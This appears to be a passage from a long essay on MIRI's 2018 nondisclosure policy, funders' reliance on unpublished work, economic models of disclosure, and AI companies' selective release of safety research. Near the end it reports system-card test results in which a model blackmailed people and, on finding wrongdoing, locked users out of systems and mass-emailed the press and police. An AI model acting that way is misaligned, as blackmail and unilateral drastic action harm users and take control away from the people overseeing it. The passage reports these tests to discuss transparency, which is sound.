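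By then MIRI had released its paper on logical induction, the result that only two reviewers had been able to assess in 2016. The method assigns probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Soares had explained how it grew out of two of the reviewed papers. One showed how to keep the probabilities consistent with logic, so that if two claims can't both be true, their probabilities add up to no more than 1. The other showed how to make them reflect observed patterns. For example, someone who has seen many digits of pi should think a distant digit is as likely to be a 5 as a 3, even without a proof. The simplest ways of doing these two things turned out to be incompatible, but logical induction did both.

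A machine learning researcher, whom Open Philanthropy didn't name, reviewed this work very positively. The researcher was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers also considered the researcher outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical research. By then it was also less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had made several other grants in AI safety.

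One favourable review is easy to overrate. If each of 20 excellent researchers had a 5% chance of being very impressed by a weak result, there would be a 64% chance that at least one was. So it matters how many others had looked at the work and were not impressed, and Open Philanthropy gave no count. But its conclusion was fairly modest. It was still sceptical of the research, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, and had become more confident only that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". One well-informed enthusiast is reasonable evidence for that claim, because research of this kind can prove valuable even if most experts dislike it.

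The reviewer's report wasn't public, so other donors had to rely on Open Philanthropy's account of it, though they could at least read the paper. Publishing also gained MIRI the interest of a respected person outside its circle of advisers, which the private presentation in 2016 had not done.

### Why MIRI stopped publishing

In November 2018 MIRI announced nondisclosure by default, saying it intended to keep private the technical details of a line of research it had begun the year before (MIRI 2018). Its staff wrote the announcement together, and Soares endorsed and signed it. The research aimed to find new foundations for AI that people could understand and direct from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks through many small adjustments. Researchers would build software to test their ideas, much of it in the programming language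 Haskell.

Soares had several reasons for the policy. The first was speed, because MIRI believed that time was short and that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time away from developing better ones. He also thought researchers did better work when they didn't have to defend their intuitions to a wide audience.

Another reason was that the research might also advance AI capabilities. Soares gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound to show how large the error might be. It makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so a safety insight like that would be fine to share. Probability theory can't sort photographs of cats by itself, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. Soares didn't know which example MIRI's insights would resemble, and thought it might take years to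 find out.

He also worried about researchers censoring themselves. Someone who expects to publish may avoid a promising thought because it might be dangerous, without working out whether it is. MIRI had tried retreats and rooms where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside, and researchers reported that they could think more freely there. This is the most interesting of Soares's reasons, because secrecy would help even if every idea turned out to be harmless. But the evidence was thin. It came from the researchers' own reports, and two years later MIRI (2020) acknowledged that much of the energy at small research retreats presumably came from their novelty and short duration.

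Finally, Soares doubted that outsiders were missing much. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, whose many discoveries about electromagnetism filled hundreds of detailed pages. Most scientists could wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce them to a few equations. Machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction, and people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had written them.

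This last reason fits badly with the fear of spillover. If the work was too raw for other safety researchers to use, it was presumably also too raw for anyone else to turn into a more powerful AI system. Soares would answer that the danger lies in what people might build on an idea five or ten years later, but safety researchers could build on it during those years too. His position makes most sense if capability researchers are better than safety researchers at exploiting unfinished ideas. He didn't argue for this, though it is possible, since there are many more capability researchers.

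The reasons also support different amounts of secrecy. Saving time is a reason not to write polished papers, but not a reason to keep a visitor from reading the rough notes. Fear of spillover is a reason to keep ideas away from people who would misuse them. Only the concern about self-censorship counts much against showing the work to one discreet reader, and then only if the researchers would mind that reader.

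### The costs MIRI expected

MIRI was frank about the price. It listed five costs:

- It would be harder to attract new researchers and to tell which of them were good.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's insights.
- MIRI would get less useful feedback from visitors and other scientists.
- It would be harder to raise money, because prospective donors would see less of the work.
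- Keeping secrets would take effort and cause social friction.

Soares expected these drawbacks to be substantial. He planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment, and wasn't very worried about slowing other researchers down. MIRI would probably bear the rest in full. The list includes the loss of feedback, which is close to undetected error, but doesn't name undetected error itself. MIRI had good reason to list it separately, because in the 2016 reviews one outsider had found gaps that two other readers hadn't identified.

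MIRI could adopt the policy partly because its public work had attracted money. Soares said that MIRI hadn't adopted it years earlier because of these drawbacks, and that it seemed workable now that funding was less of a constraint. MIRI had enjoyed "significant financial success" over the previous year, and Open Philanthropy's larger grant had arrived at the start of that year.

Soares told readers that if they weren't excited by logical induction or MIRI's published decision theory, they probably wouldn't be excited by the new work. He was inviting donors to use the old papers as a proxy for the hidden ones. This was honest advice, and somewhat useful to donors who already had a firm opinion of the old papers. Open Philanthropy's advisers had raised doubts about the importance of the old work, and those doubts would carry over to the new work, but nobody outside MIRI could check whether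 the new results were correct.

Soares also said that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of a known problem from Agent Foundations, and that a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually". Until the paper appeared, outsiders could only note the claim, which was evidence of little beyond what Soares believed.

### Paying for work that outsiders couldn't read

Open Philanthropy went on funding MIRI and gave it considerably more than before. The four grants for general support were as follows.

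| Grant | Amount | Basis that Open Philanthropy described |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Review of five papers and results, plus MIRI's wider influence |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | Very positive review of logical induction |
| February 2019, with an addition in November | $2,652,500 over two years | Earlier write-ups, with a committee setting the amount |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Earlier write-ups, with a committee setting the amount |

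These add up to about $14.6 million, of which 71% came after MIRI had stopped publishing most of its work. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), the pros and cons of the grant looked much as they had in its past write-ups, which dealt with Agent Foundations papers and logical induction. Open Philanthropy used nearly the same words for the 2020 grant. Neither the 2019 nor the 2020 notice describes a technical review of the new programme, or the deeper reassessment that Open Philanthropy had planned in 2016 as a condition of further support. Open Philanthropy may have looked at private material without saying so, but other donors had no way to know.

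The committee that set the amounts consisted of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, members read material the organisations had submitted and met to discuss it. Each member then proposed how to divide a fixed budget among several grantees, with the option of saving some for later, and Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals.

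Because the 2020 grant was an average of what members wanted to give, its size reveals little about how many of them believed in MIRI's hidden work, or why. Suppose three members want to give an organisation $2 million, $4 million and $12 million. The grant is $6 million, which none of them proposed and which is well above what two of them thought right. Open Philanthropy chose averaging to leave room for individual judgement instead of requiring a majority or a consensus. That makes sense for risky research, where a lone enthusiast is sometimes right.

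Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that it had found it hard to understand its grantees well enough to hold them to account, and that it felt it wasn't vetting them as closely as it ideally would. It had noticed that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations went deeper than they did. It discontinued the committee in February 2022.

Such misplaced confidence can become circular. In 2017 MIRI reported that Open Philanthropy might increase its support if other donors gave enough to keep Open Philanthropy's share to no more than half. Smaller donors may have given partly because Open Philanthropy did. If so, each side was treating the other's money as a sign that somebody had examined the research. Nobody has counted how many donors reasoned this way. Open Philanthropy's share later rose above half, to $4.38 million, or about 69%, of the roughly $6.4 million in support that MIRI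 listed for 2020.

### From steady progress to failure

MIRI publicly assessed the programme twice before most of it ended. In December 2019 it reported "steady progress" but said it was disappointed with the concrete results so far. Open Philanthropy then made its largest grant to MIRI in 2020. That December, MIRI announced that the programme had "largely failed".

When Soares said the project had failed, he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep giving it most of their effort. He didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Part of the trouble was that the research was slow, and he thought powerful AI might arrive before it could be finished. Some staff left, some moved to other projects, and some stayed to see whether they could rescue it.

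In 2016 MIRI expected to spend $1.8 million to $2 million. In 2020 it spent slightly more than $7.4 million, above its central estimate of $6.8 million, and attributed the excess largely to moving staff and taking precautions during the pandemic. The new programme was its largest focus, but MIRI didn't publish how much it spent on it.

An outsider who followed only MIRI's public research in 2020 could easily have missed that anything was wrong. Scott Garrabrant published a new mathematical framework for describing agents and their environments. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed a theory of how to reason when every hypothesis under consideration may be false. Others wrote about decision theory and compared proposals for building safe AI. MIRI warned readers, correctly, that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so a donor couldn't have inferred the state of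 the main programme from its publications.

The 2019 statement is harder to assess. A programme making "steady progress" with disappointing results could have been about to succeed or about to collapse. Donors had only MIRI's summary to go on, and the disappointing results turned out to be more informative than the reported progress.

In 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over technical research. MIRI now thought it very unlikely that alignment research could progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and it wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more capable than people. The change made part of MIRI's work easier for outsiders to see, because campaigning is public, but it did not give them access to the earlier unpublished research.

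In 2025, a prospective donor asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years. The donor suggested that for projects too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still say how many hours each had taken, roughly what kind of project it was and whether it was still running. The request was sensible, because such a list would give outsiders a rough idea of MIRI's effort without revealing its ideas, though it would not show whether the research was sound.

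A MIRI employee, speaking mostly for himself, replied that secrecy wasn't the reason MIRI lacked an exhaustive list. He said MIRI published some outputs, and budget figures in some years, but wanted the freedom to try many unusual things without justifying each one at length. In his view, donors who wanted a specific, measurable product should give less of their money to MIRI. He counted Agent Foundations and a recent book as clear successes. He said a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing, but he still thought it had been the right bet. His dates don't quite match those of the programme Soares had given up on by the end of 2020, and an outsider can't tell from his description whether he meant the same project.

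He added that MIRI seemed well calibrated when it estimated a project's chance of success. This would be useful to donors if they had a dated list of the estimates to compare with the outcomes. Soares had supplied such a list for the paper reviews in 2016, so anyone can see that he was right about the general reception but wrong about the best paper.

### Was the money a mistake?

The failure is a weaker argument than it seems against funding research that outsiders can't see, because most people who funded this kind of work expected it to fail. Open Philanthropy had said only that it had a nontrivial chance of being very valuable.

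Suppose a donor thinks a research group is equally likely to be a good bet, with a 10% chance of success, or a poor one, with a 1% chance. A good bet fails 90% of the time and a poor one 99% of the time, so if the group's project fails, the probability that the group was a good bet falls only from 50% to about 48%. After ten independent failures in a row, it would still be about 28%. These percentages are invented, but a single failure is weak evidence whenever success is unlikely in both cases.

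A critic who calls the funding a mistake would have to show that the chances of success were too low, or the sums too large, given what people knew at the time. Some of the relevant evidence was public. MIRI had said that it wanted an alternative to gradient descent, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy's advisers had already agreed that the older agenda was unlikely to help if deep learning reached transformative AI fairly soon. Deep learning has since come to dominate the field, but even in 2018 a donor could reasonably have used this evidence to doubt the new programme's importance without seeing its code. A defender could reply that an alternative to deep learning was worth exploring because so few people were working on one, and that a small chance of success would have been enough to justify the funding.

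The rest of the evidence is in the work itself, and it matters because each of Soares's three possible causes of failure calls for a different response. If MIRI carried out a good idea badly, somebody else should try again, perhaps with different staff. If the problem was too hard for the time available, the next attempt needs far more people or a narrower goal. If the theory was wrong, nobody should repeat it. A donor considering a similar project would want to know which of these was true, and so would a researcher about to spend five years on one. Soares had full access to the work and was still unsure. Outside experts might have done no better, but in 2016 one of them noticed a problem that MIRI's own authors had missed.

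MIRI's announcement is also decent evidence of its honesty. MIRI needed to raise money, and it could have kept reporting steady progress to donors who had no means of contradicting it. Instead it said that its main project had largely failed, and it held no formal fundraiser that winter because its plans weren't settled. The announcement is also some evidence of effort, since people seldom invent a project only to report that it failed. But outsiders can learn little from it about whether MIRI's assessment was accurate. Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope, some of their colleagues wanted to continue, and an outside reader might have sided with either group.

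The original reasons for secrecy are weaker for a project that has failed. Secrecy no longer protects much research time, and an audience can't inhibit researchers who have moved on. Spillover may still be a concern, because an idea that fails as a route to safe AI could help someone build a more powerful system, and MIRI had said that it might carry some of the insights into later work. That could justify withholding particular techniques, but it seems a weaker reason to withhold a general account of what MIRI tried and where it got stuck, which would save the next group from rediscovering the same obstacles.

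## What an outsider can infer from silence

When MIRI stopped publishing most of its work, its donors had to decide how to interpret the lack of published research. One donor, who writes under the name Larks, worked through the problem in public. For several years from 2016, he reviewed the main AI safety organisations annually, comparing what each had produced with what it had spent.

### Larks's dilemma

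Larks thought that donors who pay whenever a researcher says "trust me, it's very important and has to be secret" will attract charlatans, but that donors who refuse to fund secret research give researchers a reason to reveal dangerous ideas for money. He also wondered whether it was wise to tell people that somebody else was doing secret research.

Larks listed several reasons besides danger why an organisation might publish nothing. It may have failed to produce anything publishable. Its staff may enjoy fooling themselves into thinking they have exciting secrets, or they may be doing something bad and want to hide it. A year later he added that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent and presumably thought their work was important, but that many talented, reclusive teams have spent years on something pointless. A donor who visits such a team and finds everyone busy learns that they are working,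 but not whether their results are correct or important.

Larks had been a summer fellow at MIRI, had friends on the staff, and had donated for many years because he thought its work was groundbreaking and hard to replace. He also thought MIRI's position might make extreme secrecy necessary. But in 2018 he decided that he couldn't give "in good faith" to an organisation that disclosed so little.

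He had financial reasons too. MIRI had one of the largest budgets in the field, about $4.8 million for 2019, and enough reserves to cover about a year and a half of expenses. He gave instead to a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, whose work he could read. He only had to think these were better options than MIRI, so his decision doesn't mean he thought MIRI was probably wasting its money.

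Larks believed that new organisations should get their money from people who know them well. As an organisation matures and its quality becomes easier to verify, it can raise money from a wider group of less expert donors. Nondisclosure reverses this, so in 2018 MIRI, then 18 years old, was asking its donors for the kind of trust a new organisation needs.

### His remedies and the replies

One remedy Larks considered was to leave secret research to people of impeccable morals, whose moral code the donor understands and trusts. He didn't think MIRI's staff met that standard, and said the same of many other organisations. Even if they had, good character is a much better safeguard against defrauding donors than against researchers fooling themselves.

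He also suggested that large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to small donors, though he knew of no such arrangement at MIRI. Finally, he asked whether employees might leak evidence of wrongdoing while keeping dangerous ideas secret.

Larks planned to start paying individual researchers after they had done useful work, because he disliked paying in advance for uncertain output. This would keep out charlatans, but it can't reward a finding that stays secret permanently.

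The fullest reply came from a reader of the 2019 review who still recommended giving to MIRI. This reader found most of MIRI's papers confusing and had never relied on other experts to check them. The reader trusted MIRI because of its published reasoning about which problems mattered, so the new policy removed little that the reader had been using. The reader also argued that outsiders had hardly checked the work even when it was open, because academics weren't interested and the few independent researchers who engaged with it already doubted that it would succeed. Somebody else fairly pointed out that Open Philanthropy had organised an evaluation, though such close checking was rare.

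MIRI's defender thought Larks's other explanations were unlikely because MIRI had held back good results before. It had spent almost six months deciding whether to release logical induction. This history is decent evidence that MIRI would keep quiet about a good result, but much weaker evidence that it had one in 2019, since an organisation with nothing to release would have been just as quiet.

The defender also teased Larks for worrying in one paragraph that MIRI had no good research, and in the next that it was hiding the field's best research from potential recruits. But Larks could reasonably worry about both, because he didn't know which was true and either would be a loss.

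They also disagreed about self-reports. MIRI had said that its progress in 2019 was slower than expected. Larks gave this little weight because he thought organisations' accounts of their own progress differ mainly in how hard they are trying to sell themselves. The defender would have been more worried if MIRI had said that everything was fine. The defender also feared finding out after about five years that MIRI had been losing faith in the research all along, and so hoped MIRI would write up a few clear results in the meantime.

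### Silence as evidence

Larks's explanations are easier to compare as probabilities. Suppose there are 100 organisations that normally publish, and half are productive. In any year, a productive organisation has a 10% chance of publishing nothing, perhaps because its projects are unfinished, and an unproductive one has a 60% chance. Then 5 productive and 30 unproductive organisations are silent, so a silent organisation has a 5 in 35 chance of being productive, or about 14%. One that published has a 45 in 65 chance, or about 69%.

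Suppose instead that all 100 organisations have declared nondisclosure by default. A productive organisation is then silent with probability 0.9 and an unproductive one with probability 1. On average, 45 productive and 50 unproductive organisations are silent, so a silent one has about a 47% chance of being productive. The outsider started at 50% and has learned almost nothing, because the policy has removed the evidence that would have distinguished the two groups.

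Dividing the unproductive half among Larks's explanations gives the same result. Suppose 30 of the 50 have failed to produce anything good and know it, 15 are fooling themselves, and 5 are hiding misconduct. If they normally publish, their chances of a silent year are 70%, 40% and 60%, which average 60% across the 50, as before. The chance is lowest for those fooling themselves because they think their results are worth publishing. All these numbers are invented.

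| Explanation | Before the silent year | After it, if the organisation normally publishes | After it, under declared nondisclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive | 50% | 14% | 47% |
| Failed and knows it | 30% | 60% | 32% |
| Fooling itself | 15% | 17% | 16% |
| Hiding misconduct | 5% | 9% | 5% |

Silence from an organisation that normally publishes is strong evidence of failure. If the organisation has declared a nondisclosure policy, its silence changes the probability of each explanation by at most three percentage points.

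Waiting longer doesn't help much. Five years of silence would lower the probability from 50% to 37% if each year were independent evidence. But an organisation with a good reason to withhold its first year's work probably has the same reason in its fifth, so the actual drop would be smaller.

An outsider may learn more from the decision to adopt the policy than from the silence that follows. If unproductive organisations are twice as likely to adopt it, because it spares them embarrassment, the 47% drops to 31%. If productive ones are twice as likely to adopt it, because they more often have something dangerous to hide, it rises to 64%. Timing helps show which is more plausible, since a policy announced before the research begins is unlikely to be a cover for its failure. MIRI's timing was ambiguous. It announced the policy near the end of a year in which Larks thought it had published essentially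 nothing. But a year earlier he had understood that MIRI would be doing some secret research, which he expected to be mostly in addition to its existing programmes.

MIRI's default was to withhold harmless results as well as dangerous ones. Withholding only the dangerous ones would preserve more of the evidence. If a productive organisation with this narrower policy got five results a year, each with a 30% chance of being too dangerous to release, the chance that it would publish nothing that year would be 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. Complete silence would then be strong evidence that an organisation was unproductive. The real chance would be higher, because results from one programme tend to be dangerous or harmless together. Still, an organisation that publishes its harmless results gives outsiders some reason to believe that its withheld results exist.

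### If publishing costs nothing

These calculations take the chance of silence as given. But an organisation chooses whether to publish and can anticipate what outsiders will conclude if it doesn't. Economists have studied this problem in markets where a seller knows the quality of a product and the buyer doesn't.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, described a seller whose boxes can each hold up to 100 apples. Only the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may stay silent or make a vague statement, but may not lie. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty.

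Suppose a research organisation's main finding is worth 0, 5 or 10 to a donor, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and that the donor pays the finding's expected value given what the organisation has disclosed. If nobody published, every organisation would get 3, so one with a finding worth 10 would do better to publish it and get 10. Once donors expect that, silence means a finding worth 0 or 5, with an average of about 2.2, so an organisation with a finding worth 5 publishes as well. Only organisations with a finding worth 0 stay silent, and donors pay them nothing. Economists call this process unravelling.

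In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who decides which facts to show a customer. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the customer is extremely sceptical and assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

A donor who applied this reasoning to MIRI would have valued its hidden work at zero. But the result holds only if disclosure is free. *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) considers the case where disclosure is costly. *A More General Framework to Analyze Whether Voluntary Disclosure is Insufficient* (Celik, 2014) explains that sellers whose quality is below some threshold then stay silent.

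The threshold is easy to work out in a simple case. Let the quality of research be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let publishing cost *c*, which is less than one half. Call the threshold *t*. Silent organisations have qualities between 0 and *t*, so donors pay them the average, *t*/2. An organisation exactly at the threshold would get *t* − *c* by publishing, and it must be indifferent between the two:

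*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*

Organisations publish if the quality of their research is above 2*c*, where *c* is the cost of publishing, and the rest stay silent. If the cost is 0.1, organisations with quality above 0.2 publish, and the average quality of unpublished research is 0.1. If the cost is 0.4, only those above 0.8 publish, and the unpublished average is 0.4. Once the cost reaches 0.5, no organisation gains by publishing, so outsiders can infer nothing about quality from silence.

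For a research group, *c* might be the months that staff spend writing papers. Silence is then weaker evidence of poor quality than it was for the apple seller, but groups still always publish the best research. A donor who sees no papers can conclude that the work was below the threshold.

Jovanovic concluded that sellers disclose more than is good for society. In the standard model, as Celik explains, disclosure only moves money between buyer and seller, so whatever the seller spent on it is wasted. That may be true of some papers that researchers write mainly to impress funders, but many papers also help other researchers or let them find mistakes. Celik showed that even in an ordinary market, sellers can disclose too little. Buyers who buy nothing from a silent seller may miss a product they would have wanted. Similarly, a donor who gives nothing to silent organisations may miss one they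 would have wanted to fund.

### When the best finding is the dangerous one

In AI safety, the penalty for publishing can depend on the finding, and the most useful finding may also be the most dangerous. In this example, the values are again 0, 5 and 10, with the same probabilities, and only publishing the finding worth 10 carries a penalty. That penalty is 9, which represents how much the organisation minds the harm that others might do with the idea.

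Suppose organisations with a finding worth 5 publish and the rest stay silent. Out of 100 organisations, 60 are silent; 50 of these have nothing and 10 have the important result. A silent organisation therefore has a one in six chance of having the important result, and donors pay each silent organisation 10/6, or about 1.67. The table shows whether any organisation would do better by switching.

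| Value of finding | Gain from silence | Gain from publishing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 0 | Silence |
| 5 | 1.67 | 5 | Publish |
| 10 | 1.67 | 10 − 9 = 1 | Silence |

No organisation would gain by changing its decision about whether to publish, so this is an equilibrium. When an organisation is silent, an outsider should lower their estimate of the expected value of its work from 3 to 1.67, but raise their estimate of the chance that it has the important result from 10% to about 17%. A donor who wants steady, useful research should therefore prefer organisations that publish, while a donor looking for a rare breakthrough has to consider the silent ones.

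Such a donor will waste about 83 of every 100 units given to silent organisations, because that money goes to organisations with nothing. Each organisation with the important result gets 1.67 units for work worth 10. On average the donor gets fair value, but never learns which organisations provided it.

The same numbers also allow a second equilibrium. If donors decide that silence is worth nothing, an organisation with the dangerous finding gets 0 by staying silent and 1 by publishing, so it publishes. Then only organisations with no findings stay silent, which confirms the donors' suspicion. Larks feared this would happen if donors refused to pay for secret work. A small donor can't do much to prevent it, because the payment for silence depends on what donors do as a group.

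Generous donors can lead to the same outcome. If it costs less than 1 to set up an organisation that does nothing and claims to have secrets, people will keep setting them up as long as silence pays more than the setup costs. Once there are more than 90 empty organisations for every 10 that hold the important but dangerous finding, the average payment falls below 1, and the organisations with the finding do better to publish it. The dangerous ideas then become public even though donors have already paid charlatans for their silence.

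The organisation must also care a great deal about harm to other people. It stays silent only if it counts the harm from publishing as more than about 8.33. If the full harm is 9 but the organisation counts only half of it, publishing is worth 5.5 to it, so it publishes. In that respect, Larks was right to ask about the morals of the people doing secret research.

### Where real organisations differ from the models

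These models assume that an organisation knows how good its own work is. Georgiadis shows in *Module 13*, a set of economics lecture notes, that silence is weaker evidence of low quality when some sellers don't know their own quality. Suppose 100 organisations have findings that are equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, and only half of the organisations know which they have. The 25 that know their findings are worth 10 publish, and the other 75 stay silent. Of those 75, 25 know their findings are worth 0, and 50 don't know and have findings worth 5 on average. The unpublished findings are therefore worth about 3.3 on average, whereas they would be worth 0 if every organisation knew the value of its own.

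Uncertainty also complicates the case for making organisations reveal everything they learn. In this example, an organisation that may hide a bad result expects 6.7 if it tests its finding and 3.3 if it doesn't. If a rule forces it to disclose the result, it expects 5 either way and has no financial reason to test. Safety researchers usually have other reasons to test their ideas, but a regulator should consider this effect before demanding every result.

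Disclosure also has to be easy to check. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers, which a patient might need years of medical training to understand. Much of MIRI's published work was similarly hard for outsiders to evaluate, so publishing the new research wouldn't have made its quality obvious to most donors.

Grossman's solution for products that are hard to describe was a warranty. A buyer can't easily judge how well a car is built but can tell when it breaks down, so the seller promises to pay if it does. A research group could offer to return a grant if it had no useful result after five years. But good safety research often fails, and a nonprofit that has spent the money on salaries can't give it back. It may also take much longer than five years to learn whether a result reduces the risk from powerful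 AI.

Extreme scepticism is possible in Milgrom's model because the customer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, an assumption Milgrom called extreme. A donor to a secretive organisation may know that it withholds results, but not whether it has one result or twenty. Milgrom also studied a customer who has time for only a few facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always shows the most favourable ones. Organisations that publish part of their work may also select their most favourable results, so outsiders have to interpret what these organisations leave out as well as complete silence.

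The apple seller also benefits because every buyer prefers more apples. *Private disclosure* (De Meza, 1984) found that a seller may disclose too little when customers want different things, even if the seller is honest and disclosure is free. AI safety donors also disagree about which research matters, as MIRI's reviewers did in 2016. An organisation that reveals its approach may please some donors and lose others, so it may prefer to stay vague even when its work is good.

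Penalties for concealment can change what silence means. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models companies that risk a lawsuit if they hide bad news. The risk makes them less likely to hide bad news and also less likely to announce good news, so silence can be a favourable sign. Larks's hope that employees would leak evidence of wrongdoing relies on similar reasoning. If 5% of secretive organisations are hiding misconduct and somebody would expose it 80% of the time, then the absence of a leak lowers the chance that an organisation is hiding misconduct to about 1%. But staff can leak only what they know, so the absence of a leak does little to rule out a team that is fooling itself.

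Finally, the seller in these models wants the highest possible price, but MIRI was not short of money in 2018. An organisation with enough money may not mind if donors draw the worst conclusion, so its silence is weaker evidence that it has nothing to show. Larks saw a danger in large reserves, because a charity that no longer needs to convince its donors is more likely to go wrong without anyone stopping it.

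## How AI companies choose which safety research to release

MIRI announced that it would publish very little. The large AI companies are harder to interpret because they publish some of their safety research and withhold the rest, usually without saying how much they have withheld or why. An outsider can read the published research closely and still misjudge the company if it chose that research to make itself look good.

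Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reports that, for about a decade, companies attracted academics with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. After ChatGPT came out, the top firms began asking staff to keep results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers.

### Google DeepMind's approval process

The Financial Times gave the most detailed public account of Google DeepMind's rules in April 2025. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They described a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers, introduced so that competitors wouldn't benefit from them, according to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026). *Google’s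 DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers also needed several approvals before they could publish.

Some of the reported decisions had little to do with protecting techniques. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that Google DeepMind held back comparisons that made its Gemini models look bad, and sometimes blocked papers about weaknesses in other companies' systems because it didn't want to appear hostile. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that those systems included OpenAI's models. Together, these decisions would make AI models in general, not just Gemini, look safer and more reliable than they are.

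Google DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. It acknowledged that the policy had changed. According to *Shifting Tides*, Joshua Berkowitz's blog post about the report, the company also said it follows responsible disclosure for security flaws, which means telling a system's maker about a flaw and allowing time for a fix before describing the flaw publicly.

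The critical quotations that other outlets repeated from the report are anonymous, and people who left over a policy are not neutral about it. But Carlini (2025) had made a similar complaint under his own name a few weeks earlier in *Career Update*, which explained why he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years of work on machine learning security. He thought research on security flaws should be open by default. He said the company's leaders didn't share this belief, and that getting papers approved had become considerably harder as a result.

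Carlini pointed out that outsiders wouldn't have noticed the restrictions because he had kept publishing, which he managed only by forcing his papers through "regardless of what the rules say". A steady flow of papers from a company is poor evidence that its rules are lenient, because the papers may come from a few stubborn people with good reputations while their colleagues give up.

He also wanted scientific papers to be free of promotional exaggeration and legalistic hedging. He kept the details of his complaints private, so it isn't clear how often reviewers asked researchers to add either. If they did, readers may have seen some adverse findings in a milder form than the researchers intended.

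The tighter publication rules may have made it harder for Google DeepMind to keep staff. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, which tracks technical workers, showing that the company hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened the company's appeal. Current and former staff also mentioned rivals' cash offers, low morale and the prospect of shares in companies that had not yet gone public, so the rules probably explain only part of the fall.

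### OpenAI and Anthropic

Outsiders know less about how OpenAI and Anthropic decide which safety research to release. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that much of the company's safety work had not been published. He had seen the work from inside but gave no figure.

Two other former OpenAI employees have spoken anonymously. One, a policy researcher, said that approval had come to require more and more steps, and that it was much harder to publish a paper about a problem without also offering a solution. The other said that the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, had mostly been free to publish. OpenAI has since disbanded that team. Both accounts may be accurate, because they concern different teams and probably different years.

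If OpenAI prefers to publish problems that come with solutions, its papers will make AI safety look easier than it is. The unsolved problems, where outside researchers could help most, would stay unpublished.

Carlini described Anthropic's approach shortly before he started work there. He had spent well over twenty hours talking to people ranging from the co-founders to junior researchers. As he understood it, Anthropic doesn't publish how it trains its best models or designs its products, but publishes safety research because it thinks safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage. He admitted that he had received some special treatment and didn't know whether anyone else would get the same assurances. His account is good evidence of what Anthropic told a researcher it wanted to hire.

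An anonymous Anthropic researcher said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, although some work stayed private. A second anonymous Anthropic researcher gave a similar account in 2025, saying that researchers were "generally very free to publish things" but that teams weighed how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it.

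Anthropic has published some unflattering results. Its 2025 system card for Claude 4, which describes the company's tests of the new models, reported cases of blackmail in test scenarios. It also reported that the model sometimes locked users out of systems, or sent mass emails to the press and the police, when it found evidence of serious wrongdoing. Much of the news coverage was hostile. Some readers thought it unfair for a company to suffer for publishing such tests when competitors might have found similar behaviour and said nothing.

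### How much the companies publish

Outsiders cannot judge how selective a company is without knowing what share of its safety research it releases. The available counts cover only published research or measure something else.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024, or about 2.6 a month from the three companies combined. It included a paper if the company had put it on its website or if the first author listed the company as an affiliation. This count doesn't show what share of their safety research the companies published, because the total number of studies they completed is unknown. Eighty papers would be nearly all of their research if they had completed 90 studies, but only a fifth if they had completed 400.

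*Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, a July 2026 preprint by Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis, is a much larger count that covers AI research of every kind. It includes 317 private AI companies that had reached a value of more than $1 billion between 1998 and 2025. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports that 166 of them, or 52%, had never led a paper. *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche* (Grasso, 2026) explains that a company counted as leading a paper if a member of its staff was the first or last author.

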